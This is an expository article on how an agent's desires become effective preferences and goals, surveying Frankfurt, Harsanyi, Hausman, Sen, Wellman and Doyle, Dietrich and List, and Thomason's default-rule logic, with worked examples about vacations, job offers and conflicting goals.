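# Effective preferences and general desires: which wants guide action, and how conflicts between them are resolved

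## Desires, preferences, goals and intentions

Philosophers of action and decision theorists study how an agent's wants lead to action. An agent is a person or anything else that chooses and acts. Agents want many things at once and cannot have them all, so only some of their wants guide any given choice. A want that guides a choice is an *effective preference*. *Desires* are a wider class that includes every attitude in favour of something, whether or not the agent ever acts on it. Theorists usually require effective preferences, but not desires, to be consistent with one another.

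In *Desires and Defaults* (2010), the working version of a 2000 conference paper, the logician Richmond Thomason starts with someone who would like to take a long vacation and would also like to save more money this year, but can't do both.

She has two desires here. Wanting the vacation doesn't commit her to taking it, and there is nothing wrong with also wanting something that rules it out. Thomason expects immediate desires to conflict routinely.

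A *preference* is comparative. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi says that a desire is a favourable attitude toward one object, while a preference ranks one object against another. If our traveller would sooner give up the vacation than the savings, she prefers saving, but we couldn't tell this from her two desires taken separately. Harsanyi thinks we can define desiring A as preferring to have A rather than not have it, but he argues that we can't define preference in terms of desire. On this definition, the traveller desires the vacation if she prefers having it to going without, other things being equal. That condition is needed because once she counts the lost savings, she may well prefer to go without the vacation and yet still want it. When she has counted everything she cares about and put her options in order, she has an *overall ranking*.

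A *goal* is a desire that the agent has adopted for pursuit. Another of Thomason's vacationers has a list of places he definitely wants to visit. When he checks the fares and dates, he finds that the trip would cost too much and that he would spend too much of it in transit, so he cuts the list. He could not have known which stops to cut before he did the planning. Classical planning programs in artificial intelligence cannot revise their goals this way, because they take them as given and search only for a way to reach them.

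An *intention* is a commitment to a course of action, and it shapes later planning. In Thomason's example, a person who would like a nap can't take one because they intend to catch a plane. The plan is already in place, so the traveller need not weigh sleep against travel again. Goals are looser. Our saver can have the goal of saving more this year without having settled on how to do it.

### Standing and momentary desires, ends and means

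Some desires last for months, though the person rarely notices them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he buys them, but he isn't thinking about them for most of that time. Philosophers call this a *standing* desire. A desire is *occurrent*, or momentary, when it is active in the person's mind, even if they don't act on it. For example, someone who gets up to make breakfast may still be longing for bed.

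A momentary desire and a lasting one can each exist without the other. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Federico Burdman describes a pregnant woman who doesn't usually like strawberries but one day craves them, with no lasting disposition behind the craving. He also describes a student whose desire to graduate continues during sleep.

Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a standing desire is just a tendency to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain things. When a new tin of tea on a kitchen counter catches Nora's eye, the natural explanation is that she likes to know what tea is available to her, though she wasn't thinking about tea a moment earlier. This matters for the study of action because a want can guide what someone does without being felt at the time, as the wish to save money probably does for most people who have it.

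A second distinction is between wanting something for itself (an *intrinsic* desire) and wanting it as a means to something else (an *instrumental* desire). Our traveller wants time off work so that she can go away, and if she gives up on the vacation, she no longer has a reason to want the time off. Many desires are both intrinsic and instrumental. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the *realizer* desire, where the thing wanted is an instance of what the person wants for itself. Someone who wants to be a tolerant person may want not to yell at the drunk outside the window, because holding back is a way of being tolerant rather than a means to it.

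Ends and means also affect each other. Harsanyi imagines a choice between two concerts, one with clearly better music. A person may still go to the worse one because the ticket for the better one costs too much or the journey takes too long, so a preference between two ends can depend entirely on the means. Means can also become ends. An engineering student who takes up mathematics as a tool may come to find it interesting in its own right, a change Harsanyi calls transmutation.

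### Three kinds of conflict

"I can't have both" covers several different situations, and they call for different responses.

**Desires that no possible world could satisfy together.** A man wants to phone his brother tonight and also wants not to phone him tonight. No change in his circumstances would let him satisfy both desires. Such conflicts are common. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, points out that a person can want to do something and also want to refrain from doing it. The conflict is not evidence that one of the desires is fake. Even a single desire can be impossible to satisfy under any circumstances, if someone can really want pi to be a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers).

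**Desires that clash only because of the facts.** The traveller's desires for a vacation and for savings are an example, since she could have both with a higher salary or cheaper flights. She has to act on what she believes about these facts, and she can be mistaken. If she overestimates the fares, she may give up a trip she could have afforded. This is why theorists usually define the consistency they require of goals relative to the agent's beliefs. Goals are *jointly achievable* when the agent could reach all of them together, given what she believes.

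A desire can also conflict with a belief about what is feasible. In another version of Thomason's example, the person would like a long vacation, would need time off to take it, and can't get time off. There is no competing desire to weigh, and wanting the vacation more would not help. Thomason's hiker faces the same kind of conflict. She thinks it will rain, knows she'll get wet if it does, and wouldn't like getting wet. She should conclude that she will get wet, since any other conclusion would be wishful thinking. Thomason's logic therefore gives beliefs priority over desires whenever they conflict.

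He illustrates what would happen otherwise with a man who is out, believes his umbrella is at home, and wants to have it with him in an hour. If the man's wanting the umbrella could settle where it will be, standing and waiting for an hour would count as a plan for getting it.

The belief rules out the vacation as a goal, but the desire to go remains. Some theories of desire have difficulty explaining this. On the most widely held one, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about, and it's hard to see what those actions are when someone wishes never to have been born. Defenders of the theory can reply that such attitudes are wishes and not true desires, or that the disposition exists but reasonable people are unlikely to act on it. I don't think this dispute matters much to the question of what guides action, since a want that no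 action can serve gives no guidance on either view.

### One distinction under several names

Several writers distinguish wants in general from the wants that guide action, but they use different terms. Frankfurt uses "desire" for the broad class and "will" for a desire that actually leads a person to act. Thomason distinguishes wishes from the wants that survive as practical goals. Belief-desire-intention software, a design for programs that choose among plans and carry them out, takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this design, a program's desires are distinct from its goals, which it has adopted for active pursuit. Going to a party and staying at home can both be desires of the program, but they can't both be its goals at the same time.

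T. M. Scanlon (2002) describes three stages in *Reasons and Passions*. The first is a seeming, as when the taste of a chocolate dessert seems to someone to be a reason for having it. The second is an assessing, in which the person can judge whether it is a good reason. The third is an opting. There is often sufficient reason for any of several options, such as several careers, and the person simply adopts one, which changes what there is reason to do afterwards.

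| | Broad class | What guides action | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | desire | will, or effective desire | it moves the person to act, or would |
| Thomason | wish | want, or goal | it survives conflict with beliefs, plans and other wishes |
| Belief-desire-intention software | desire | goal | the agent adopts it, consistently with its other goals |
| Scanlon | seeming | opting | the person chooses it from among the options with good enough reasons |

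The right-hand column shows that these are not quite the same distinction. Frankfurt's test is causal, while the others concern what the agent has selected. Ted Sider's teaching notes, *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, shorten Frankfurt's test to the desire that "succeeds in producing action", though Frankfurt also counts a desire that would move the person if he acted. Suppose the traveller adopts saving as her goal but then books the flights anyway. She wanted to save, in the strict sense, by Thomason's test, but her will was to go on vacation by Frankfurt's. Frankfurt accepts this consequence. He says that will and intention differ, because a person with a settled intention may still do something else when a conflicting desire proves more effective.

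### What "effective" can mean

The same ambiguity turns up in everyday talk about strong and weak desires. Harsanyi takes the sentence "Jack's desire for A is stronger than his desire for B" and finds at least three things that it could mean:

- Jack feels the desire for A more intensely.
- Jack would prefer, if he had to choose, that his desire for A be the one to get its object.
- Jack will actually try to get A, and not B, when he has to choose.

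Harsanyi gives the example of Jack, a heavy smoker. After much thought, Jack concludes that the pleasure of smoking doesn't justify the long-run danger to his health, and he decides to quit. When the urge comes, though, he usually lights up. His desire to quit is stronger in the sense that he prefers quitting, but his desire to smoke is stronger in the sense that he acts on it, and Harsanyi supposes that he also feels it more intensely. Jack shows what philosophers call *weakness of will*, or akrasia, which is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best.

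Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, and on a strict version of that method this description is wrong, because Jack prefers smoking, whatever he tells his friends. Harsanyi rejects the strict version. His evidence that Jack really prefers to quit is that Jack has gone to a doctor for help. This is reasonable evidence, but going to the doctor is also something Jack does. So his desire to quit moves him to act when he makes the appointment, but not when he has a cigarette in his hand. It makes little sense to call a desire effective or ineffective without specifying the situation.

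Burdman reaches a similar view of desire strength from more recent work, and goes further. He treats felt intensity, the value a person places on the object, and the power to motivate as separate dimensions, and argues that strength doesn't consist in any one of them. Feelings alone are a poor guide to strength. A person who crosses the road to buy groceries wants to cross it, but this wanting may not feel like anything. Burdman also cites an experiment by Juliano and Brandon (1998) in which smokers reported more craving when they expected a chance to smoke soon. He thinks the expectation changed how pressing the desire felt, not how strong it was. He adds two more dimensions, how long a desire persists and how often it comes back. Addictive desires last long and recur often, and he thinks the frequency of cravings may trouble people trying to abstain more than the force of any single craving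 does.

A desire's *motivational strength* is its power to produce action. Gary Watson (1975) observes in *Free Agency* that if the stronger desire is by definition the one the person acted on, then saying that Jack smoked because his desire to smoke was stronger explains nothing. Burdman follows Alfred Mele in treating motivational strength as a causal power that a desire has whether or not the person acts on it. For example, if lightning left a man unable even to attempt an action, some of his desires would still have been stronger than others when it struck.

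Watson finds the same double meaning in the phrase "what one most wants", which can mean either the object of a person's strongest desire or what the person values most. An inquiry into effective preferences therefore involves two questions: which wants move an agent, and which ones the agent settles on. Predicting whether Jack will smoke on Saturday night requires an answer to the first, while his doctor needs an answer to the second to know what he came in for.

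## How separate desires combine into an overall ranking

An agent has to compare her desires to choose between them, and a list of desires contains no comparisons. Our traveller could list all her desires, including those for the vacation and the savings, and still not know whether to book the flights.

Two people with the same desires can choose differently. Harsanyi thinks that human beings have much the same basic desires, including desires for health, security, friendship, knowledge and a job that suits them, but their preferences vary far more. Two parents may both want to do well at work and to see their children, yet divide the week differently because they give the two desires different priorities.

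### Why strength doesn't supply the ranking

A possible remedy is to attach a strength to each desire, so that "Jack prefers A to B" means "Jack's desire for A is stronger than his desire for B". Harsanyi argues that this definition is circular.

If "stronger" refers to felt intensity or to power over action, the definition implies that Jack the smoker prefers smoking, which is wrong. It gives the right answer only if the "stronger" desire is the one Jack would prefer to have satisfied. But that makes the definition circular, because we would have to know that Jack prefers to quit before we could know that his desire to quit is stronger.

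Harsanyi considers building people's priorities into the descriptions of their desires, so that a full description of the traveller's desire to save would mention that it takes priority over her desire for a vacation. He thinks this just hides her preferences inside her desires and needlessly blurs a useful distinction. The distinction matters for economics, where a *utility function* assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Economists can construct one from a person's preferences, if those are orderly enough, but not from desires alone.

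A successful definition of "stronger" would have to match Jack's preferences without relying on them. Burdman's dimensions of desire strength suggest two more candidates. One is how often a desire comes back, but Jack's desire to smoke probably comes back more often than his desire to quit. The other is how much a person values the object. This matches Jack's preferences but relies on them, because valuing health more than cigarettes already means ranking them.

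### What an overall ranking includes

If preferences aren't strengths of desire, what are they? The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends an answer from his 2012 book. He holds that preferences, as economists use the term, are what his title describes:

- They are *evaluations* because they are rankings that influence choice.
- They are *comparative* because they rank alternatives against each other.
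- They are *subjective* because they rank alternatives as the agent understands them.
- They are *total* because everything that influences a choice, apart from the agent's beliefs and the constraints on what is possible, does so by influencing the preferences.

The last condition is the most controversial. Jill might rank her options by how much she would enjoy them, or by how much they would benefit her uncle. Each of these is a partial ranking, and neither matches her total ranking unless it covers all that matters to her. (Donald Davidson draws a similar line between partial and overall judgements in his account of weakness of will.)

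Hausman requires preferences to be total because economists use them to predict choices. Economists assume that an agent who knows her options never picks one when she prefers another. If an agent's moral commitments could influence her choice without affecting her preferences, an economist who knew her preferences and beliefs might still predict the wrong choice.

Hausman denies that choices define preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs, which are separate from preferences. *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's review of Hausman's 2012 book, gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, when he could in fact have eloped with her. If his choice defined his preference, we would have to say that he preferred death to eloping.

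Erik Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects this account and argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. He reads Hausman as committing economists to a theory that people form preferences by making and combining a great many partial evaluations. According to Hausman, Angner's objections include that economists' practice shows little sign of such a process and that cognitive science has more or less refuted it.

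Hausman replies that he never thought people could do this. A complete and orderly ranking of everything would be "a remarkable intellectual achievement", and economists who assume one are idealizing. The idealization does little harm when someone chooses from a short list of cars. He admits that some of his wording suggested Angner's reading, but says a total ranking need not be careful. Jill's might be based partly on whims and collapse when she thinks about it.

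The reply meets the objection, but if an evaluation is only a ranking that influences choice, then Hausman has told us what a preference must take into account without explaining how people form one. He accepts this, and says that the economists' model is a very poor choice for understanding deliberation.

Johanna Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, doubts that people have such rankings in their heads. In her example, a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next. The everyday explanation is that she prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. A decision theorist who describes her options as "coffee" and "tea" will find her choices inconsistent. She isn't indifferent between the two either, since each morning she would have put up with some inconvenience to get the drink she chose.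 To treat her choices as consistent, the theorist has to describe the options in much more detail, including the meeting, the quality of the coffee and whether the milk is running out.

Thoma points out that the desires in everyday explanations have simple objects, such as tasting coffee, while the preferences in decision theory have very detailed ones. She sees no reason to suppose that people usually have attitudes to these detailed outcomes. Someone can weigh one simple desire against another and make a choice without forming a detailed preference first. She concludes that preferences in decision theory should just describe what agents choose or would choose, which also lets the theory cover rats and pigeons.

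Hausman answers that the theorist needs only as much detail as the case requires, and here it is enough to distinguish days with a meeting from days without. Observed choices have the same problem, since Thoma might drink tea on a quiet day because of a sore throat. He also thinks that hypothetical choices depend on beliefs, since to say that someone would choose toast over bran flakes is to say that she is disposed to choose toast if she *believes* she has the choice. But he concedes, following Francesco Guala, that committees, animals and robots can have preferences too, so his account describes only human preferences.

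Hausman shows that Thoma's own reading also needs idealization, but he doesn't show that people have the detailed attitudes she doubts. On either view, Thoma seems right about the more modest claim that any preferences people have between detailed outcomes come at least partly from weighing simpler likes and dislikes.

### Choosing against one's preferences

The economist Amartya Sen thinks that some of what moves people doesn't belong in their preferences. His *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. According to Aki Lehtinen's *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (2013), people act from sympathy when they pursue their own interests but those interests depend on how others are doing. For example, a father who can't enjoy his evening while his daughter is miserable cheers her up partly for his own sake. People act from commitment when their interests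 don't depend on the other person in this way. Sen thinks that someone acting from commitment can choose against their own preferences.

In one of Sen's examples, a plane passenger lowers his window shade so that the person next to him can play a silly computer game. He would rather keep it open, but lowers it out of courtesy. Sen considers this a choice against preference.

Hausman disagrees, because on his account courtesy helps determine the passenger's ranking. He argues that anyone who thinks the passenger acted against his preferences has misdescribed the options, because the passenger's acceptance of the rules of courtesy excludes leaving the shade open. Given those rules, he most prefers to lower it. Sen also suggests that we could treat such rules as constraints, like a lack of money. Hausman replies that a constraint makes an option unavailable, and the passenger could have left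 the shade open.

Lehtinen finds this unconvincing. It isn't very plausible that the passenger preferred the lowered shade, and he was not mistaken about his own options, whatever an observer may have thought. Lehtinen believes the argument works only for people who already accept that preferences are total.

Hausman's better argument comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When experimenters set up such games with money, many people cooperate. If preferences include commitments, an economist can say that these players care about more than money and so are not really in a prisoner's dilemma. If commitments instead compete with preferences, the economist can know what the players prefer and believe and still not know what they will do, and Hausman asks what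 else would determine their choice.

Lehtinen agrees that the payoffs in a game should include everything that motivates the players. But he notes that game theorists already need more than preferences and beliefs to predict play. They also need a *solution concept*, a rule that selects which strategies the players will adopt. Commitment could in principle be part of that rule, though he admits it would be very hard to formalize.

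The dispute is partly about what "preference" means. If the passenger's overall ranking counts everything he cares about, it includes courtesy and ranks lowering the shade first. Sen can accept this and still use "preference" in a narrower sense. His example still shows that any method of building the ranking must start from more than what the passenger would enjoy, because enjoyment alone would lead him to leave the shade open.

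### Weighted sums

The most familiar method is to score each option on each thing the agent cares about, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Decancq reports that Hausman treats this approach, called multi-attribute utility theory, as a model of how preferences form. In this model, the agent's preferences over properties, which Hausman calls distal, combine with beliefs about which options have those properties to produce final preferences among the options.

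Suppose someone has two job offers and cares about pay and free time. She scores each job out of ten on both.

| | Pay | Free time | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Job B | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

If she gives pay a weight of 0.6 and free time a weight of 0.4, job A scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0 and job B scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8, so she should take A. With equal weights, she should take B. The jobs tie when the weight on pay is 4/7, or about 0.57. A small change in the weights can therefore change the decision, even though she has the same two desires throughout.

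The weights depend on the scales used to score the jobs, so they can't just record that pay matters more to her. If she scored free time out of 20 instead of 10, job A would get 6 for free time and job B would get 14. With the same weights, 0.6 for pay and 0.4 for free time, A would total 7.2 and B 8.6. She would switch to B although nothing about her or the jobs had changed. Halving the weight on free time relative to pay would restore her original ranking.

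A weight expresses a rate of exchange. Suppose she is indifferent between job B and a third job that scores 7 on pay and 4 on free time. She is then willing to give up three points of free time for two points of pay, which fixes the weights at 0.6 for pay and 0.4 for free time. From this one judgement we can calculate that she prefers A to B.

Harsanyi's circularity returns in a milder form, because we have learned the weights from her preferences. The method is still useful, since a few easy comparisons can settle many hard ones, but it doesn't derive preferences from desires alone. Decancq makes a similar complaint about Hausman's distal preferences, which seem to postpone the question, since we still have to explain where they come from.

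Weighted sums also assume that the things an agent cares about contribute separately, which is often false. Most people want to wear a raincoat when they are out in the rain but not otherwise. A weighted sum has to give wearing a raincoat the same value whether or not it is raining, so no choice of weights produces the right ranking.

### Desires that hold other things equal

Many people couldn't say how many points of free time they would trade for a point of pay. A second method needs no weights and relies only on what a person wants *other things equal*. Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle (1991) developed it in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* for AI planning programs, which pursue goals but usually can't rank them. Their definition of "goal" is really a definition of desire, because it considers only whether something is desirable and sets aside any commitment to pursuing it.

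They divide every possible outcome into two parts. One part is whether the thing in question, call it G, is true. The other part is everything else the agent cares about, call it *r*. The agent desires G when, for every value of *r*,

(G, *r*) ≽ (not-G, *r*), whenever both combinations are possible,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". The desire is strict if (G, *r*) is actually better for at least one value of *r*.

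The phrase "for every value of *r*" means that each comparison is between outcomes that differ only in G. Without it, the definition would be far too demanding. Wellman and Doyle imagine a hungry monkey that wants bananas. Some outcomes with bananas are worse for it than some without them, for example if it slips on a peel along the way. The monkey still wants bananas, because having them is better when everything else is the same. But a planner that considers only whether the monkey gets bananas may well choose a bad plan.

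The traveller has four possible outcomes: vacation and savings, vacation only, savings only, and neither. By the definition, since she wants the vacation other things equal, having both is at least as good as savings only, and vacation only is at least as good as neither. Since she also wants the savings other things equal, having both is at least as good as vacation only, and savings only is at least as good as neither. Having both therefore comes first and neither comes last. But the definition doesn't determine how vacation only ranks against savings only, because they differ in both respects.

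The method permits conflicting desires without choosing between them. The traveller's two desires are consistent with ranking the vacation above the savings or the savings above the vacation. Wellman and Doyle prove that, if every combination of goals and other factors is possible, the goals imply that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when every ranking compatible with the goals places it at least as high. If the traveller can't afford both, the top outcome is unavailable, and her desires don't rank the vacation alone against the savings alone.

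The share of outcome pairs that the method can compare falls quickly as desires are added. With two independent desires, it compares five of the six pairs. With ten, there are 1,024 combinations of satisfied and unsatisfied desires, and the method compares only about 11 percent of the pairs, those in which one outcome satisfies everything the other does and more. Weights provide information about the relative strength of competing goals, which Wellman and Doyle say is needed to guarantee a unique choice in every case.

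Wellman and Doyle's raincoat example shows how much the definition depends on what counts as "other things". If the weather is one of the things held fixed, the agent desires neither to wear a raincoat nor not to wear one, because the preference reverses when the rain stops. Wellman and Doyle suggest several repairs. We could say that the agent wants to wear a raincoat *if out in the rain*, or that the agent's more basic desire is to stay dry. But someone could also divide up the outcomes so that the only possible comparisons are between wearing and not wearing a raincoat in the rain. Wearing one would then count as an unconditional desire.

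For the same reason, the definition handles some conflicts better than others. The traveller's desires have different objects, so they can coexist. The man who wants to phone his brother tonight and also wants not to phone him is harder to describe. He can't have a strict desire for both on any single way of dividing up the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle prove that if he isn't simply indifferent, and there is a division on which he has a strict desire for neither, then each can count as a strict desire on some other division. A defender of the definition would have to say that he wants to phone under one description of the situation, perhaps as making peace, and wants not to under another, perhaps as giving in.

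### Reasons that motivate at a particular time

Both methods hold the agent's concerns fixed. In practice, people attend to only some features of their options, and which ones can change. Harsanyi remarks that even when people reason about their preferences, they consider only the attributes that seem particularly important. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Franz Dietrich and Christian List, 2013) builds a theory around this kind of selection.

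In their theory, an agent's preferences depend on two things. One is a set of motivating reasons, which are properties of the options that currently move the agent. The other is a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of such properties. Call the set of motivating properties M, and write M(x) for the properties in M that option x has. The rule is then:

x ≽ y, given M, exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y),

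where ≥ is the weighing relation. To compare two options, we delete every property that isn't currently motivating, and see which of the remaining combinations ranks higher.

In a simplified version of the two-job example, job A pays well, while job B offers free time and is near the applicant's parents. Her weighing relation might rank free time together with closeness to her parents first, good pay second, and free time alone third.

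| Properties that motivate her | Those job A has | Those job B has | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pay, free time | Good pay | Free time | A |
| Good pay, free time, near her parents | Good pay | Free time, near her parents | B |

At first she doesn't think about where the jobs are, and she prefers A. Then her father falls ill, and living near her parents begins to matter to her, so she now prefers B. Her preference changed because the set of properties that motivate her changed, while the jobs and her ranking of the combinations stayed the same.

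Because the weighing relation ranks whole combinations of properties, it can also represent an agent who ranks "raincoat and rain" above "rain" but ranks "raincoat" alone below having neither. No weighted sum allows this. The theory is harder to apply as a result, because ten properties need only ten weights in a weighted sum but form 1,024 combinations that a weighing relation may have to rank.

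Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe two ways context can affect a choice. It can change which properties motivate the agent, as the father's illness does. It can also give an option a property that motivates the agent. For example, a guest who takes a biscuit from a full plate may refuse the same biscuit when no others are left, because it now has the property of being the last one.

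The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the theory as essentially multi-attribute utility theory, rebranded and with some added flexibility. The flexibility is useful, but it would make explanation too easy if a theorist could account for any change of mind by saying that a new property has become motivating. The rule does exclude some changes. For example, if the applicant begins to care about a sea view and neither job has one, her preference between them must stay the same. For most other changes, we would want independent evidence of what motivates her, such as what she asks about at the interviews.

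### Weighing features and weighing desires

Dietrich and List's motivating reasons are properties of the jobs, such as being near the applicant's parents, rather than facts about her desires. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend a similar picture of deliberation in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990). They agree that a desire is always in the background of an intentional action, helping to cause and explain it, but it need not be in the foreground, among the things the person considers. The applicant thinks about her hours and her father's health, and doesn't usually think, "I have a desire to be near my parents, and job B would satisfy it."

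The difference matters if her desires might change. Suppose she could take a pill that removed her desire to be near her parents. If the reason to take job B were that it would satisfy that desire, the pill would serve her just as well as the job. She would presumably refuse it, because she cares about her father, who would still be ill.

Sometimes a desire is itself one of the features a person weighs. Jack might stay away from a party because he knows he will crave a cigarette there. He treats the craving as a fact about the evening, like the loud music. In ordinary deliberation, though, people consider the things they desire rather than the desires themselves.

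This affects how we should read "combining desires". In the two-job example, the applicant scores pay and free time, and her desires appear only as the weights she gives them. Thoma reports that Pettit makes a stronger claim elsewhere, that people's attitudes to detailed outcomes are *fully* explained by their attitudes to the properties of those outcomes. Thoma herself claims only a partial explanation. Harsanyi leaves more for the agent to do. After judging how desirable each attribute is and how far each option has it, a person usually still has reasons on both sides and must decide which set is more important.

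### Whether desires or preferences are more basic

In *Preferences vs. Desires*, Armin Schulz (2015) asks whether the states that motivate people are fundamentally attitudes to single things, like desires, or comparisons, like preferences. He considers the question overlooked. Harsanyi's remarks fit both answers, because he calls desire the simpler and more fundamental notion but defines it in terms of preference.

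It is hard to tell from an agent's choices whether its mind contains a number for each option, representing how much the agent wants it, or only comparisons between options. Numbers determine comparisons, and if the comparisons are orderly, without gaps or cycles, a theorist can assign numbers that match them. Either kind of mind could therefore produce the same choices. Storing numbers for ten options would take only ten entries, while storing every comparison would take 45, but an agent could also make each comparison only when it is needed.

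The methods for combining desires give some support to the view that preferences come first. Weights record the trades someone would accept, Wellman and Doyle define desires in terms of preferences, and Dietrich and List start from a ranking of combinations. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List 2014) calls that ranking the "fundamental preference relation". Harsanyi, however, argues that a theory confined to preferences would miss the important regularity that people with very different preferences share most of their basic desires.

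Ambivalence is a more direct argument against reducing desires to preferences. If the reduction worked, we could derive every fact about what a person desires from facts about which options they prefer. Conflicts that depend on circumstances, like the traveller's, are no problem for the reduction, since we can ask how she would rank outcomes in which she gets both things she wants, only one, or neither.

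Some desires conflict necessarily, meaning that no possible situation satisfies them both. For example, a runner may want a challenge for its own sake. A challenge has to include something she is averse to, such as pain. So she wants the pain as part of the challenge, but she also wants not to feel it.

If the pain is what makes the race challenging, her preferences don't show that she is averse to the pain of the race she has chosen. To show this, we would need to compare that race with one that is exactly the same but painless, which is impossible. If we compare it instead with a race that lacks both the pain and the challenge, she prefers the painful race.

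A defender of the reduction could point out that she avoids pain elsewhere, such as at the dentist, but this shows only that she dislikes pain when it isn't part of a challenge. If she were content with the pain during a race, it would no longer make the race a challenge. The defender could also point out that she prefers the less painful of two equally challenging races, where exhaustion or fear makes up the difference in difficulty. That preference would reveal an aversion to pain. The same comparison wouldn't work for unpleasantness in general, because any challenge of this kind has to contain some unpleasantness.

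If the reduction fails, decision theory may be an incomplete account of acting rationally on one's own desires, since it works with preferences over options. The runner's preference for running the race is enough for her to decide whether to enter. But someone who knew only that preference would not know that she also wants to avoid part of what she has chosen.

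## How compatible goals are chosen from conflicting desires

We need a procedure to get from a person's desires to her goals, because we can't work out which things she will pursue together just from how much she wants each one. The procedure takes her desires, her priorities and her beliefs about what is possible, and produces one or more sets of goals that she can achieve together. This section covers how she finds such a set. It assumes that goals should be jointly achievable, and a later section discusses why.

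### Strongest first or best set

Suppose someone would like to do four things in the coming year: take a long holiday (worth 6 to her), save money (5), visit her parents (4) and take a course (3). The holiday would use up the money she wants to save and the weeks she needs for the course, so she can't combine it with either of those goals. None of the other goals conflict. Suppose also that a set of goals is worth the sum of its members' values.

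Adopting the strongest desire first, then the next strongest that is compatible with those already adopted, and so on, can miss the best combination. Suppose a woman wants to take a holiday (worth 6 to her), save money (5), visit her parents (4) and take a course (3), but the holiday rules out both saving and the course. This procedure leaves her with the holiday and the visit to her parents, worth 6 + 4 = 10. If she gave up the holiday, she could have the other three, worth 5 + 4 + 3 = 12.

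Taking the strongest desire first fails here because it compares the holiday with one rival at a time. The holiday, at 6, outweighs saving (5) and the course (3) separately, but not the two together (8). The loss can be much larger. If the holiday excluded ten desires worth 5 each, this method would still have her choose it, and she would give up 50 to get 6.

She could avoid the mistake by checking every combination. Four desires form only 16 combinations, but thirty form more than a billion. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of a diner with a moderately sized menu and wine list, which allow over 400,000 different meals. Diners quickly find a reasonably good choice and weigh it against a few alternatives, rather than comparing every meal. The same method would work for our four desires. Starting from the holiday and her parents, she could consider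 dropping the holiday and find that she would gain 8 and lose 6.

Whether taking the strongest first is a mistake also depends on whether her weaker desires can together outweigh a stronger one. In *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre rank an agent's desires by priority and compare decisions by which desires each leaves unsatisfied. Decision A is better than decision B if every desire that only A leaves unsatisfied is weaker than some desire that only B leaves unsatisfied. Under this rule, the holiday outranks saving and the course together, and it would outrank any number of weaker desires.

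With priorities like these, choosing the strongest desire first always finds the best set. Numbers can represent such priorities if each value is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. Some of our priorities may be like this. For example, a parent might refuse to endanger a child for any number of pleasant evenings. But few people want a holiday so much that no combination of smaller things could make up for missing it.

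A conflict can also arise among three or more desires even when any two of them are compatible. Someone with £1,000 may want three trips that cost £400 each. She can afford any two but not all three, so a procedure that only checked pairs would miss the conflict.

### Desires as default rules

Logicians have developed an approach that needs no numbers, only *default rules*, which Raymond Reiter introduced in a 1980 paper. A default rule lets us draw a conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it. For example, if all we know about Tweety is that she is a bird, a default rule lets us conclude that she flies. If we then learn that she is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from what we know still follows when we learn more.

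Default rules can conflict. In an example from Thomason, a man has reason to believe that his porch light is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off, and reason to believe that it is on, because it was on when he last saw it. He can apply either rule, but its conclusion then blocks the other, so there are two possible sets of conclusions, which logicians call *extensions*. An extension contains everything that follows from the facts and the applied rules, and no further rule can add to it without a contradiction.

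A cautious reasoner would accept only what all the extensions share, and so would form no opinion about the light. A bolder one would choose one extension. The man in the example chooses to believe the light is off because his daughter is pretty reliable.

Thomason proposes treating desires, too, as default rules. A desire for a holiday makes the holiday a goal unless something rules it out. This fits the fact that desires lead to action when nothing opposes them, can conflict, and can be set aside without going away.

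We can apply this to our four desires. Each becomes a default rule with no conditions, and we add the fact that the holiday excludes saving and the course. There are then two extensions:

- the holiday and her parents
- saving, her parents and the course

A smaller set, such as her parents and the course, is not an extension, because she could still add saving to it. The rules narrow the ten compatible combinations, counting the empty one, to two without using any numbers. To choose between the two, we need to know more about her priorities. We get the second set if we add up the values, but the first if we rank the rules and always apply the highest-ranked one first.

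### Keeping wishes out of the evidence

If beliefs and desires are both default rules, an agent might reach conclusions about the world from what it wants. This is why Thomason gives beliefs priority, as we saw with his hiker. His logic labels each rule as a belief or a desire, and the hiker has three:

1. It will rain (belief).
2. If it rains, I will get wet (belief).
3. If it rains, I won't get wet (desire).

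The third rule represents her wish to stay dry. Her beliefs take priority over her desires, which means she can't apply a desire rule if her belief rules, given what she has concluded so far, would contradict it.

To test whether a set of conclusions is an extension, we try to rebuild it from the rules, never applying a rule that contradicts the set. If we get back exactly the same set, it is an extension.

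Suppose we guess that it will rain and she will get wet. Rule 1 has no conditions and fits the guess, so we add rain. Rule 2 applies once we have rain, so we add that she gets wet. Rule 3 contradicts the guess, so we can't use it. No rules are left, and we have rebuilt the guess exactly.

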